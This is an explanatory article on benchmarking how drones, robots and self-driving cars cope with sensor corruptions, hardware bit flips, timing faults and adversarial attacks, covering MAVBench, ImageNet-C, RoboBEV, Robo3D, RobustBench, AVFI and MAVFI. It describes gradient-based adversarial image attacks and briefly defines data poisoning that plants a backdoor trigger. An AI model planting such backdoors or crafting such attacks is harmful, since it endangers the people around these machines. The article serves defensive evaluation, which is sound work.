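# Benchmarking fault tolerance, adversarial robustness and recovery in robots and autonomous vehicles

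## Faults, attacks and recovery in a machine that senses and acts

A robotics benchmark is one or more fixed tasks with fixed scoring rules, which lets engineers compare robots or robot software. Most benchmarks measure accuracy or speed in good conditions, with a clean camera, a chip that computes correctly and nobody trying to make the machine crash. In a resilience benchmark, the tester blurs the camera image, flips bits in memory, delays a message or alters a road sign, and then records what the machine does.

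*Fault tolerance* means continuing the task despite accidental faults in sensors, hardware, software or communication. *Adversarial robustness* means continuing the task despite disturbances chosen to cause failure. *Recovery* means performing the task acceptably again after a disturbance has disrupted it.

### One delivery flight

*MAVBench* (Boroujerdian, Genc and colleagues, 2019) provides five simulated missions for studying the onboard computers of small drones. In one, a drone has to carry a package across a site full of obstacles, drop it and fly home.

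The drone's camera records colour and distance, while a satellite receiver and motion sensors supply position and acceleration. Perception software uses these readings to estimate the drone's position and build a three-dimensional map of small cubes (voxels), each with a probability that something occupies it. Planning software searches the map for a path that avoids obstacles and smooths out sharp turns, which would waste energy. Control software compares the drone's position with the path and corrects any drift, and a small separate processor translates its commands into instructions for the rotors. This cycle repeats as the drone moves, and the planner computes a new path if a new obstacle blocks the current one.

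On the computer that Boroujerdian and colleagues used, updating the map took 630 milliseconds and planning took 182, while issuing a command took 1. Those delays limit how fast the drone may fly. The distance it covers while the computer is still working, plus the distance it needs for braking, has to fit into the stopping distance d. That gives a top safe speed of

v_max = a_max (√(δt² + 2d/a_max) − δt)

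where δt is the delay from camera pixel to response and a_max is the greatest acceleration the drone can manage. For their simulated drone the limit drops from 8.83 metres per second with no delay to 1.57 with a delay of four seconds. So a fault can endanger the flight without producing a single wrong number. It only has to make the computer late.

Not every robot has these separate stages. *Analyzing and Improving Resilience and Robustness of Autonomous Systems*, a 2022 survey by Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues, also describes end-to-end learning, in which one learned policy goes straight from sensor data to action. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy of this sort. It turns camera images and a verbal instruction ("put the cup on the shelf") into movements of a robot arm. The loop remains, since each movement changes the next image, but there is no intermediate map or planned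 path for an engineer to inspect. With the delivery drone, a tester can corrupt only the map and watch what the planner does. With a single policy, the tester can access the images, the instruction, the numbers inside the network and the resulting actions, but it is harder to find which part of the process went wrong. Wan and colleagues add that such a policy has to do well over a long run of decisions, so a fault at one step can carry over into later ones.

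### From fault to failure

In dependable computing, a *fault* is a cause, such as a particle of radiation striking a memory chip. An *error* is the resulting wrong state inside the system, for example when a bit reads 1 instead of 0 and a voxel of empty air counts as wall. A *failure* is what an outside observer would notice, such as a drone that never arrives. These terms are used loosely in robotics papers, and Wan and colleagues list "soft errors" among the hardware faults.

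The chain can break at either link. The struck bit may sit in memory that no program reads again, or the wrong voxel may have correct neighbours that make up for it. Wan and colleagues use the second effect to explain why a drone often survives faults in its perception software. This is called *masking*, and it makes the number of faults a poor guide to the number of crashes. The worst cases for an engineer are errors that are neither masked nor reported. When hardware returns a wrong result without raising an error signal, the error is called a *silent data corruption*.

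Failures also vary in severity. In *Grand Challenges in Resilience*, Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) call a software crash or hang a hard failure and a missed deadline a soft one, though a missed deadline may still be serious for a drone flying near its speed limit.

*Fault injection* means deliberately introducing a fault into a running system to observe its effect, so testers don't have to wait for radiation to cause one. *Perturbation* is a broader term for any controlled change to inputs, internal state, commands or surroundings, and *severity* is the graded strength of that change.

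The design of a test depends heavily on how long the fault lasts. A transient fault, such as one caused by a radiation strike, happens once, so the tester has to choose when as well as where to inject it. The same flipped bit may be harmless over an open field but fatal in a doorway. A permanent fault, such as a memory cell stuck at 1, corrupts every pass through the loop in the same way. Faults in low-voltage memory fall between these two types. Designers lower the voltage to save energy, but some cells then start to fail. Wan and colleagues describe the same cells failing repeatedly in a given chip, with the number of failing cells rising exponentially as the voltage falls. Testers usually measure severity by the *bit error rate*, the fraction of stored or computed bits that flip.

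The same survey sorts the sources of trouble by where they enter the system. Slightly condensed, the scheme looks like this:

| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Input data | Blur, brightness or poor contrast; noise in the camera, laser scanner, motion sensor or satellite receiver; false information from other robots in a swarm |
| Hardware | Bit flips from radiation; memory failures at low voltage; timing errors; ageing and permanently stuck parts |
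| Software | Bugs; approximations or low numerical precision that go too far; messages that arrive late, out of order or not at all |
| Attack | Inputs crafted to fool a learned model; poisoned training data; bit flips that an attacker induces on purpose |

The scheme was made by people who study computing, and it omits some faults that arise outside it. It has no row for a broken rotor, although Alexis (2020), in *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy*, lists actuator failure and wear among the internal faults that a robot has to tolerate. It also has no row for a mistaken or ambiguous instruction from a person, which is an obvious source of failure for a VLA model. Bagchi and colleagues come closer with their category of "unexpected inputs", which covers unpredictable data from people and the physical world.

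The second and last rows of the table can contain the same physical event. Radiation can flip a bit in memory, and so can an attacker using Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Accidents follow some distribution, so a tester can sample from it and report an average. But an attacker searches for the one bit that brings the drone down, and an average over a million harmless bits doesn't measure that risk. A test of adversarial robustness therefore needs a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In data poisoning, for instance, the attacker can alter part of the training data and wants to plant a backdoor, so that a chosen pattern in a later image triggers a chosen output.

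### Replaying data and closing the loop

In an open-loop test, the software receives recorded data, such as a thousand photographs of streets, and its outputs don't affect what it receives next. The tester compares those outputs with the right answers. In a *closed-loop test*, the system's actions change what it senses next, either on a real machine or in a simulator. In MAVBench, a game engine on a desktop computer draws the surroundings and computes the physics, while the drone's navigation software runs on the kind of small board a real drone would carry. The two computers exchange sensor data and flight commands over a network cable.

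Thoduka, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in Robot Benchmarking and Benchmarking for Trustworthy Robots*, argue that fixed datasets are not enough to fully evaluate a robot, because they hardly capture the feedback between sensing and acting. For example, a detector that misses a pedestrian in one of a thousand photographs loses a thousandth of its score. On the road, the same miss may have no effect because the detector finds the person in the next frame, or it may come at the moment when the car had to brake.

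Testers also choose where to measure performance. A *component-level measure* scores the output of one part, such as an object detector. An *end-to-end measure* scores the behavior of the whole machine, in collisions or completed missions. Open-loop tests mostly yield component-level measures and closed-loop tests mostly yield end-to-end ones, but a tester can also score the detector while the car is driving.

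The most common end-to-end measure is the *success rate*, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task. *Retained success* is the success rate under perturbation divided by the success rate without it. A robot that succeeds in 80% of undisturbed trials and 60% of disturbed ones has a retained success of 0.75. Another that goes from 40% to 36% scores higher, at 0.9, even though it succeeds less often in both conditions. Retained success is therefore useful only alongside the two success rates.

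### "Resilience" and "robustness"

Resilience and robustness, the two main terms in this subject, have no agreed meaning. Wan and colleagues define resilience as the ability to tolerate random errors and robustness as the ability to tolerate maliciously induced ones. In *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a survey of robot teams, Prorok, Malencia and colleagues call a system robust if it withstands bounded disturbances, the kind its designers could model, without changing its structure. They call it resilient if it copes with unexpected and unmodelled disturbances by transforming itself, for example by reassigning a lost robot's work. Bagchi and colleagues use resilience to cover natural failures, attacks and unexpected inputs. Alexis treats robustness as one part of resilience, alongside redundancy and resourcefulness.

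If someone sticks a patch on a stop sign and a car fails to stop, Wan and colleagues would record a lack of robustness, while Bagchi and colleagues would record a lack of resilience. Because of such differences, two papers could both report high "resilience" without having a single test in common. The word is also becoming more common. Prorok and colleagues counted about 150 engineering papers with "resilient" or "resilience" among their keywords in 2000 and over 2,200 in 2021.

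Prorok and colleagues' definition is the most demanding of the four and the hardest to turn into a benchmark. A tester has to specify the disturbances in advance, so "unmodelled" can only mean that the robot's designers did not model them. In practice, the tester has to keep some of the disturbances secret from the designers.

From here on, *resilience* covers fault tolerance, adversarial robustness and recovery. "Robustness" on its own appears only where a source uses it.

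### What the accuracy-and-speed suites measure

Several benchmark suites for robot computing already exist, and they measure what they cover well. The oldest of the four discussed here tests SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), in which a robot works out its position while mapping its surroundings. *Introducing SLAMBench, a performance and accuracy benchmarking methodology for SLAM* (2014) combined accuracy with frames per second and energy use. It reported that a slower processor on a small embedded board could match the frame rate of a faster one using no more than half the energy. MAVBench covers whole drone missions and mainly reports mission time and energy.

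The third suite, *RTRBench* by Bakhshalipour, Likhachev and Gibbons, typically measures execution time. It uses 16 small programs from perception, planning and control to find which parts of each take the most time. In one that locates a robot inside a known building, matching laser readings against the map takes 67% to 78% of the time.

*RobotPerf* (Mayoral-Vilches, Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) compares computing hardware for ROS 2, a widely used framework for passing messages between parts of a robot's software. It measures latency, throughput and power. On one image-resizing task, a specialized accelerator cut latency from 173 to 15 milliseconds.

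These rankings help with choosing a processor, but a robot could top all of them and still crash when sunlight hits its camera lens. In 2022, Wan and colleagues criticized existing suites, naming SLAMBench and RTRBench, for concentrating on efficiency and performance and leaving out resilience and robustness.

The complaint is fair to the two suites it names, but would have been slightly unfair to MAVBench. Boroujerdian and colleagues had included a small reliability study in 2019, in which heavy noise in the depth camera made one delivery in ten fail and lengthened the mission from 72 to 137 seconds. Wan and colleagues also used MAVBench for some of their own fault experiments. However, the 2019 study tested only one kind of noise in one sensor on one mission, as a demonstration of the simulator, and did not provide a standard score for comparing drones.

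Later work has mostly expanded these suites in other ways. Bodin, Wagstaff and colleagues (2018) had already added more algorithms and datasets in *SLAMBench2*. Two of the people behind RTRBench went on to develop a larger suite, RoWild, which Bakhshalipour and Gibbons present in *Agents of Autonomy* as a performance study across computing platforms. The 19 benchmarks in RobotPerf's first release include no faults or attacks, and *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), a thesis on robot security, still presents RobotPerf with the same scope as in 2023.

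That scope is called "non-functional", which is misleading here. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues use the term for things like latency, memory use and processor load, while Thoduka and colleagues use it for qualities such as fault tolerance and safety. Thoduka and colleagues find that the big robot competitions, including RoboCup, test these qualities only implicitly, for instance through a collision penalty that a team can incur and still do well.

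Researchers have measured resilience in four ways. Some test one component at a time, corrupting a detector's input images or a chip's memory and scoring that component's output. Others disturb the whole machine and score how well it carries out its mission. A third group searches for the worst disturbance that a threat model allows, rather than using fixed or random ones. A fourth group starts with a task that has already gone wrong and measures whether the robot recovers and how long that takes.

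## Testing one component at a time

To test one component, such as an object detector, an engineer takes it out of the machine, feeds it stored data with a known disturbance added, and scores its output. No car has to move, so the engineer can run a very large number of tests. *Benchmark Suite for Resilience Assessment of Deep Learning Models* (Bolchini, Bosio and colleagues, 2026) measures how often one faulty bit makes an image classifier give a wrong answer. A single network classified the same 10,000 pictures under about 16,600 different faults, for a total of about 166 million classifications. A drone would need over 300 years to complete that many trials at one minute per flight. Large numbers of trials matter because the worst outcomes are rare, and a few hundred flights would probably miss an event that happens once in a thousand.

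Component tests are also easy to repeat. Another laboratory can download the same images or list of faults, so any difference in score comes from the component and not from the weather, the track or the rest of the software. A low score also points to a particular part, whereas when a whole car crashes, engineers have to work out what failed first.

### Natural corruptions

Most corruption suites for robots copy a design from image classification. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 types of corruption to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures. The corruptions include noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression, and each comes in five severities. They called the result ImageNet-C and discouraged researchers from training networks on its corruptions, since the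 aim is to test networks on damage that was not in their training data.

The tester first measures the network's error rate on clean images, E_clean, and then its error rate E_s,c for corruption c at each severity s. Some corruptions are harder than others (fog hides more than a change of brightness does), so the tester divides by the errors of a fixed baseline, AlexNet, a network from 2012. The *corruption error* of a network f is

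CE_c = Σ_s E_s,c(f) / Σ_s E_s,c(AlexNet)

and its average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. People usually write it as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. The *relative corruption error* counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

Relative CE_c = Σ_s [E_s,c(f) − E_clean(f)] / Σ_s [E_s,c(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet)]

The two can point in opposite directions. Here are Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures for JPEG compression, averaged over the five severities, with ResNet-50 as the newer network:

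| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Error on JPEG-compressed images | 60.7% | 46.7% |
| Added by the corruption | 17.2 points | 22.8 points |

ResNet-50's corruption error is 46.7 / 60.7, or 77%, so it beats the baseline. Its relative corruption error is 22.8 / 17.2, or about 133% (the published table gives 132%, calculated from unrounded figures), so it loses more accuracy under corruption than the baseline does, even though it is more accurate overall.

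ResNet-50 is still the better choice of these two networks because it makes fewer mistakes in both conditions. The relative figure shows whether designers have made networks sturdier or only more accurate. Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet. That finding is now old, and even in 2019 it did not hold for every network. ResNeXt-101, a much larger network in the same study, had a clean error of 21.0% and a relative mCE of 80.1, so it was both more accurate and sturdier.

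The variety of corruptions matters as much as the formula. When Hendrycks and Dietterich cleaned the images with a standard noise-removal filter before classifying them, the mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suggest that the filter probably also removed fine detail from images without noise, which a suite containing only noise would not have shown.

They built a second set, ImageNet-P, which is closer to what a robot's camera records. It consists of short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame, and the score is how often the network's answer changes from one frame to the next. When the image was slowly rescaled, ResNet-18's answer changed 15.6% of the time.

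### From photographs to driving

A self-driving car usually has several cameras and often a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances as a cloud of points. Many driving systems combine the camera images into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a single map of the surroundings seen from above. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tests 33 of these systems' models on RoboBEV, a suite of eight corruptions at three severities. Six are common image problems, such as darkness, snow and motion blur. The other two are Camera Crash, which removes whole cameras, and Frame Lost, which removes random frames.

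Xie and colleagues kept the corruption error but replaced the error rate with 1 − NDS, where NDS is the nuScenes Detection Score, a mark between 0 and 1 for finding objects and judging their position, size, direction and speed. They also added a *resilience rate*, the average score under corruption divided by the clean score. It is the component-level version of retained success, and it has the same weakness, as three of their models show:

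| Model | Clean score | Resilience rate | Average score under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.422 | 71% | 0.299 |
| Sparse4D | 0.544 | 55% | 0.299 |
| SOLOFusion | 0.538 | 65% | 0.347 |

The last column is the product of the other two. Sparse4D's large lead over DETR3D on clean data disappears under corruption. Sparse4D also nearly matches SOLOFusion on clean data but scores clearly lower on corrupted data, which a clean benchmark would not show. The average also hides differences between types of corruption. In snow, SOLOFusion keeps only 26% of its clean score while Sparse4D keeps 42%, so a buyer in a snowy country might reasonably prefer Sparse4D.

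A component test in the same suite showed that the camera was a poor backup for lidar in two models that combine them. When Xie and colleagues blanked the cameras, one of the models, BEVFusion, dropped from 0.685 to 0.625 in mean average precision, a standard detection score. When they deleted all lidar points except those in a 90-degree wedge in front of the car, it dropped to 0.079. The other model, TransFusion, lost 95% of its score in the same lidar test. They had kept the wedge because no model worked at all without lidar. Engineers would have had trouble identifying this dependence on lidar from a crash.

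Lidar needs its own corruptions. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulated eight, again at three severities, and tested 34 models. To simulate fog, it models how the laser pulse weakens. Travelling through fog to an object at distance r and back multiplies the pulse's intensity by e^(−2αr), where α describes how quickly the fog absorbs light. The simulator compares the object's echo with the echo from the fog itself. If the fog's echo is stronger, the simulator replaces the real point with a false one in mid-air. It deletes whole beams to simulate dust on the scanner. To simulate dark cars, which reflect poorly, it deletes some of the points on vehicles, but the detector must still find those vehicles.

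Several of the newest models in 2023 did worse than an older baseline on one of the test sets, even though they beat it on clean data. The results also depended heavily on the scanner. Under crosstalk (stray pulses from another car's lidar), GFNet, a network that labels every point in the cloud, made about twice the baseline's errors on SemanticKITTI data but less than half on the sparser nuScenes data. Because these are ratios, part of the difference may come from the baseline, but a robustness ranking from one sensor doesn't necessarily hold for another.

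Researchers still use both suites. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (August 2026) lists ImageNet-C, Robo3D and RoboBEV as the systematic benchmarks in its area. More accurate models also still lose more when their input is degraded. In the tests of *RESBev* (2026), simulated snow cut SimpleBEV's map accuracy from 55.7 to 17.4, while BEVFormer, which was less accurate on clean data at 46.7, fell only to 28.1.

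Newer work mostly fills gaps in the older suites. Kong and colleagues acknowledged that Robo3D never applies two corruptions at once, although real fog affects the camera and the lidar together. The test protocol in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) includes fog, rain, snow and glare that disturb both sensors at once. *DRIVE-C* (2026) provides corrupted video from a forward-facing camera, but it covers only ten scenarios from two recording sessions and has no labelled objects, so it is better suited to testing software that monitors camera health than to comparing object detectors. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) reports on a 2025 competition in which 143 teams attempted five tasks, including driving and drone navigation. The best entries beat strong baselines, but combined disturbances remained an open problem.

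The large number of test suites has made results harder to compare between laboratories. Two different test sets are even called nuScenes-C, one of corrupted lidar data from Kong and colleagues and one of corrupted camera images from Xie and colleagues. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026) scores detectors in a single pass over a mixture of corruptions, whereas Robo3D averages separate scores for each type. Its new training method raised one detector's score on corrupted KITTI data from 62.2 to 67.1, but that gain can't be compared with a Robo3D result. Because corruption recipes, severities and scoring programs differ, *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) sensibly treats published scores as context and bases its claims only on baselines that its own team reran. Component test results are comparable across laboratories only when the laboratories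 use the same files and scoring code.

All of these suites are open-loop tests, a limit that *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes for the lidar benchmarks.

### Bounded attacks

A corruption suite measures a network's average performance on images with damage that wasn't designed to fool it. In an adversarial attack, the tester searches for the most harmful change to each image, within a limit called the *perturbation budget*. The usual limit, written ℓ∞, allows each pixel value to change by at most ε. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, ε is commonly 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, which a person would barely notice.

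*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images x, with correct label y, for which

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

so the network f has to be right on the original image and on every permitted variation of it. No computer can try them all. Instead the attack program calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's error. It pushes every pixel in the harmful direction, cuts the change back to the budget, and repeats. If it never finds a change that fools the network, the tester counts the image as robust.

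That last step can mislead, because a failed search doesn't prove that there was nothing to find, and a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with 50 images, 46 of which the network classifies correctly without an attack. With the same network, images and budget each time, a simple gradient attack left a robust accuracy of 58%, a stronger one left 54%, and a further attack on the images that had withstood it lowered the figure to 52%.

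When researchers choose their own attacks, their results are hard to compare, and they have an incentive to choose weak attacks. RobustBench tests every network on its leaderboard with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks run one after another. To enter, a network must have useful gradients, give the same answer each time it sees the same image, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often only hinder gradient-based attacks, so a better attack can still find images that fool the network.

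Because AutoAttack is a fixed test, a designer can tune a defence to withstand it while an attack written specifically for that defence (an *adaptive* attack) would still succeed. Croce and colleagues accept that this can happen, so they invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks and aim to show the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for each network. This is a good compromise, although it depends on someone attempting those attacks. A RobustBench score is best read as an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

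A *certified bound* is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can alter the network's answer on a given image. The share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and that have such a proof is a lower limit on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper limit. If a network has a certified figure of 40% and withstands attacks on 60% of images, its true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%. RobustBench accepts networks with such proofs but ranks them mainly by their accuracy under attack.

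Robust accuracy has improved slowly. On CIFAR-10, a well-known network from 2019 scores 59.5%, and the top entry in RobustBench's published list, from 2024, scores 73.7%. The 2024 network classifies 93.7% of clean images correctly, but it fails on about a quarter of images when an attacker may change each pixel by a barely visible amount.

A network with high robust accuracy can still do poorly in bad weather. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog. An ordinary network got 74.4% right, while three hardened against attacks got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable case, since hardening helps on average across all the corruptions, but a robot that drives outdoors needs testing against both attacks and corruptions. The attack budget also leaves out many physical attacks, such as a sticker on a stop sign, which changes a few pixels a great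 deal.

### Faults inside one network

Fault injectors alter the numbers inside a network, whereas corruptions and attacks alter its input. Well-known fault injectors include PyTorchFI and TensorFI, named after the machine-learning frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow, and Ares, which Reagen and colleagues presented in 2018. They all follow broadly the same procedure. The program runs the network without faults and saves the outputs. It then changes something inside the network, such as one bit of one weight (a number the network learned in training), runs the same inputs again and compares the outputs. It undoes the change before injecting the next fault.

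The effect of flipping a bit in a network's weight depends on which bit it is. Networks commonly store a weight as 32 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the size of the number) and 23 for the remaining digits. If the weight is 0.5, flipping its last bit changes it to about 0.50000006, which will hardly ever matter. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10^38, which can outweigh every other value in the calculation.

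Bolchini and colleagues sort the outcomes into three classes. A fault is masked if the network's output scores don't change. It is non-critical if the scores change but the predicted class stays correct. If the predicted class becomes wrong, the fault is classed as SDC-1, a silent data corruption that changes the top prediction. This definition of "masked" is stricter than a robot that uses only the predicted class would need, because non-critical faults wouldn't affect it either.

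Their suite, which first appeared online in June 2025, is meant to make such studies easier to compare. Two research groups may both report on "ResNet20" even though each has trained its own copy. To test whether this matters, Bolchini and colleagues injected the same faults in the same places in five versions of ResNet20, all about 91% accurate on CIFAR-10. Each fault held one bit of a weight permanently at 0 or 1. Versions trained with Adam, a standard training algorithm, masked at least 12% more of the faults than the others. The rate of wrong predictions differed by 0.28 percentage points between two of the versions, or about 466,000 predictions.

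The 0.28-point difference in the second result is well within the margin of error of one percentage point for Bolchini and colleagues' sample, which they drew from 17 million possible faults. The difference may well be real, because the margin is a worst-case figure and using the same faults in every version makes the comparison more precise. But the gap in masking is much stronger evidence that versions with equal accuracy can differ in fault tolerance.

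To rule out differences in training, they then converted trained PyTorch networks to TensorFlow, keeping the same weights and almost the same accuracy. In a short companion paper, *A Benchmark Suite to Evaluate DNN's Resilience*, Bolchini, Bosio and colleagues report that ResNet20 masked 41.65% of faults in PyTorch and 46.65% in TensorFlow. For most of the image classifiers, the rate of wrong predictions was nearly identical in the two frameworks. The exception was DeepLabV3, which labels every pixel of an image. Critical faults, which altered at least 1% of the pixels or made a whole class of object appear or vanish, made up 1.35% of its faults in PyTorch and 2.31% in TensorFlow, even though TensorFlow masked more faults. Bolchini and colleagues suspect that the frameworks use different methods for the same calculation and round differently.

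Comparisons of protective measures therefore have to use the same trained weights in the same framework. The suite provides 16 trained networks in both frameworks, along with the fault lists and results. Producing all of this took 38 days of continuous computing.

The suite is still a narrow sample of what can go wrong in a robot's computer. All its networks classify or segment images, so it includes no lidar detector or VLA model, though one dataset consists of German traffic signs. All the faults are permanent, but transient faults are 1,000 times as common, according to MLSysBook's textbook chapter *Robust AI*. The suite partly covers transient flips in stored weights, because these act much like permanent faults until the computer reloads the weights. It doesn't cover flips in the processor during a calculation. Bolchini and colleagues expect the framework to matter more for processor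 flips, because their effect depends on how the software carries out each layer.

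## Disturbing the whole machine and scoring the mission

A component test covers only the component's output, but an error there passes through the rest of the software before it affects the wheels, rotors or gripper. That software may mask the error, as when a planner finds a safe path despite a flaw in its map, or amplify it, as when one wrong coordinate sends a drone on a long detour. In an end-to-end test, the engineer disturbs the machine while it carries out a task and scores the outcome, such as whether the drone arrived, how long it took, or whether the car hit anything.

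Wan and colleagues contrast these measures with the usual reliability figures for processors, such as the mean time between failures, which don't show how an error spreads through the rest of the robot. Adding up the figures for all the parts doesn't show this either, because the harm depends on how data flow between the parts.

End-to-end trials are slow. One simulated drone mission takes about four minutes, so 1,000 of them take 2.8 days. These studies therefore run hundreds of trials per condition rather than millions, which is one reason some researchers search for damaging faults instead of injecting them at random.

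### Injecting faults into a simulated car

*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) presented an early fault injector for a whole self-driving car. The car drives through CARLA, a simulator of city streets with other cars, pedestrians and weather. A single neural network, trained to imitate recorded driving, takes the image from a hood camera and the car's speed and location, and outputs driving commands. The simulator and the driving software are separate programs that exchange data, so AVFI can alter the data passing in either direction. It can also alter the network itself.

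| Fault class | Where it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sensor readings on their way to the network | A foggy camera image or a wrong satellite position |
| Hardware | Processors, sensors and communication links | Flipped or stuck bits that corrupt a driving command |
| Timing | Messages between parts of the system | Commands that arrive late, out of order or not at all |
| Machine learning | The network's own weights | Noise that imitates a hardware failure |

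AVFI reports four scores. The *mission success rate* is the share of trips that the car completes within a fixed time. *Traffic violations per kilometre* include leaving the lane, driving on the curb and collisions, while *accidents per kilometre* include only the collisions. *Time to traffic violation* runs from the injection of the fault to the violation it causes, so it shows how much time a safety system would have to detect and correct the fault. The scores should be read together, because a car that stops at the first sign of trouble has hardly any accidents but completes no missions.

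The published results are preliminary and appear only as charts. Sensor faults made mission success and violations vary more between tests. Delaying the network's commands clearly raised violations per kilometre. The simulator ran at 15 frames per second, so a 30-frame delay held each command back for two seconds. That is a severe fault, because a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres in that time, though Jha and colleagues call it "a mere 2 s". The experiment is a good reason to include timing in a test suite, but it doesn't establish how much delay a car can tolerate.

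### One flipped bit in a drone

*MAVFI* (Hsiao, Wan and colleagues, 2021) traces how errors spread through a drone's separate mapping, planning and control software, which offers more places to observe them than a single network does. The tool is built on MAVBench, the drone simulator from the delivery example. The drone's software runs on ROS, the forerunner of ROS 2, as a set of *nodes*, small programs that each do one job and send each other messages. MAVFI runs as an additional node and, once per flight, flips a single bit in an instruction that one chosen node is executing.

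If the flipped bit belongs to a waypoint, one of the points on the planned path, the planner sends out a path with one wrong point without crashing or reporting an error. The node that follows the path steers towards that point, and the flight command that reaches the rotors is wrong too. In one flight with a fault in the planning software, the drone flew on until it faced an obstacle, had to plan a new path, and took 24.5% longer than it would have without the fault.

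Hsiao and colleagues flew 100 missions for each node they tested and another 100 without faults. Faults in the software that builds the three-dimensional map had little or no effect, but faults in planning and control lengthened flights by up to 57.3% and lowered the success rate by up to 8%.

Redundancy explains the difference. A wrong voxel usually has correct neighbours, but a waypoint has none, and the drone acts on all three of its coordinates and its heading. Velocity commands lack redundancy too. This also explains why the collision checker was an exception. It belongs to the perception stage in this software, but faults in it mattered because it reduces the whole map to a few values, such as the time to collision. If that time is wrong, the drone may replan for no reason or hit something. An engineer who can protect only part of the system should therefore look for values that nothing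 else duplicates, whichever stage they belong to.

The damage also depended on which bit flipped, and flips in the sign and exponent of a number were the most harmful, as in the component tests on neural networks.

In their 2022 experiments, Wan and colleagues found the same pattern when they injected faults into one typical node from each stage. They also cite a study of self-driving cars in which faults in the steering and throttle software caused more traffic violations than faults further upstream. The drone result does not independently confirm the pattern, though, because Wan helped lead both projects and the second used the method of the first.

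MAVFI leaves out memory faults because computers like the drone's normally protect their memory with error-correcting codes. Wan and colleagues tested memory separately, on a drone that a learned policy steers from start to finish, with bit error rates of up to one in ten. The policy coped with a few flipped bits, but at higher rates the flights became longer and some failed.

### Noise in every reading

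Perception looks sturdy in these experiments only because each fault was so small. Wan and colleagues also added random noise to the depth camera's distance readings on a mission from one point to another. The noise followed a normal distribution, and its standard deviation served as the severity:

| Depth noise (m) | Success rate | Energy (kJ) | Flight time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 67.5 | 124.3 |
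| 0.5 | 99% | 69.1 | 130.1 |
| 1.0 | 95% | 86.9 | 155.4 |
| 1.5 | 90% | 108.2 | 189.6 |
| 2.0 | 82% | 144.8 | 261.7 |

Unlike a flipped bit, which corrupts one voxel once, this noise corrupts neighbouring readings in frame after frame, leaving no correct data nearby to compensate. Obstacles appear larger and blurrier than they are. The drone's path repeatedly seems blocked, so the planner computes a new one. Sometimes the planner finds no path, or the drone hits something.

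Noise lengthens flights before it causes many failures. At one metre of noise, the success rate has dropped by only five points, but the average flight already takes 25% longer. The drone uses about 530 to 570 watts in every row of the table, so nearly all of the extra energy comes from staying in the air longer. A drone with 100 kilojoules on board could complete the average flight at one metre of noise but not at 1.5 metres, even though the table gives a success rate of 90% there.

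Changes in the camera image did less harm. The strongest change in brightness lowered the success rate to 96% and lengthened the flight to 145.1 seconds. Doubling the contrast lowered the success rate to 92% and lengthened the flight to 162.7 seconds. Both changes whitened some objects in the image and made them harder to detect.

### Catching a fault in flight

Hsiao and colleagues also used MAVFI to test two ways of catching errors before they reach the rotors. Both monitor the values that nodes send each other, such as waypoints, velocities and the time to collision. A drone moves smoothly, so these values normally change gradually, and a sudden jump may indicate an error. The detectors check only the sign and exponent of each number.

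The simpler detector treats the changes in each value as draws from a normal distribution. After the k-th change, x_k, it updates a running mean M and a running sum S, from which it gets the standard deviation σ:

M_k = M_(k−1) + (x_k − M_(k−1))/k

S_k = S_(k−1) + (x_k − M_(k−1))(x_k − M_k)

σ = √(S_k/(k − 1))

The engineer chooses a threshold, n. If a change lies more than n standard deviations from the mean, the detector raises an alarm and the stage that produced the value recomputes it.

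The other detector is an *autoencoder*, a small neural network that compresses all the monitored values into three numbers and then reconstructs the originals from them. Hsiao and colleagues trained it on flights without faults, so it reconstructs normal combinations of values well and abnormal ones badly. It raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds the largest error from the fault-free flights. This detector can catch a velocity that is normal on its own but doesn't fit the other values.

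They tested both in four simulated environments, with 300 flights for each success rate in the table except those without faults, which come from 100 flights:

| | Factory | Farm | Sparse obstacles | Dense obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| One flipped bit | 91.7% | 97.3% | 88.3% | 75.3% |
| With the simpler detector | 98.7% | 99.3% | 94.3% | 83.0% |
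| With the autoencoder | 99.3% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 84.7% |

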